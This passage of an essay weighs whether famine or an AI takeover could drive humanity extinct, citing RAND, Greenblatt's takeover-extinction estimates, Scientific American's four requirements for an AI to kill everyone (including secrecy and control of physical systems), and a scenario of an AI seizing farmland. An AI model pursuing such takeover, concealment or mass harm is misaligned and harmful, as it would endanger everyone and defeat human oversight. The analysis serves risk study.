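If famine killed half of humanity, more than 4 billion people would survive, about as many as were alive in the mid-1970s. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000. Vermeer's team at RAND thinks that even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise insist that an argument for extinction must explain how the survivors would die. They distinguish extinction from a permanent collapse, in which people survive but can never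 rebuild. A long famine would not prove that a collapse was permanent, since people might recover generations later.

Greenblatt guesses that the chance of human extinction after an AI takeover is about 25%. In the outcomes where humanity survives, he still expects about 35% of people, or 2.9 billion, to die.

RAND's requirements for extinction are much stricter than what a famine would require. Scientific American lists four things an AI would need: the goal of killing everyone, control of the physical systems that could do it, enough human help and secrecy to succeed, and the ability to carry on afterward without people. An AI could cause a famine without the first or the last. Survivors would still have soil, rain and seed, so to kill them the AI would have to do something more, such as take nearly all the farmland, as in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario.
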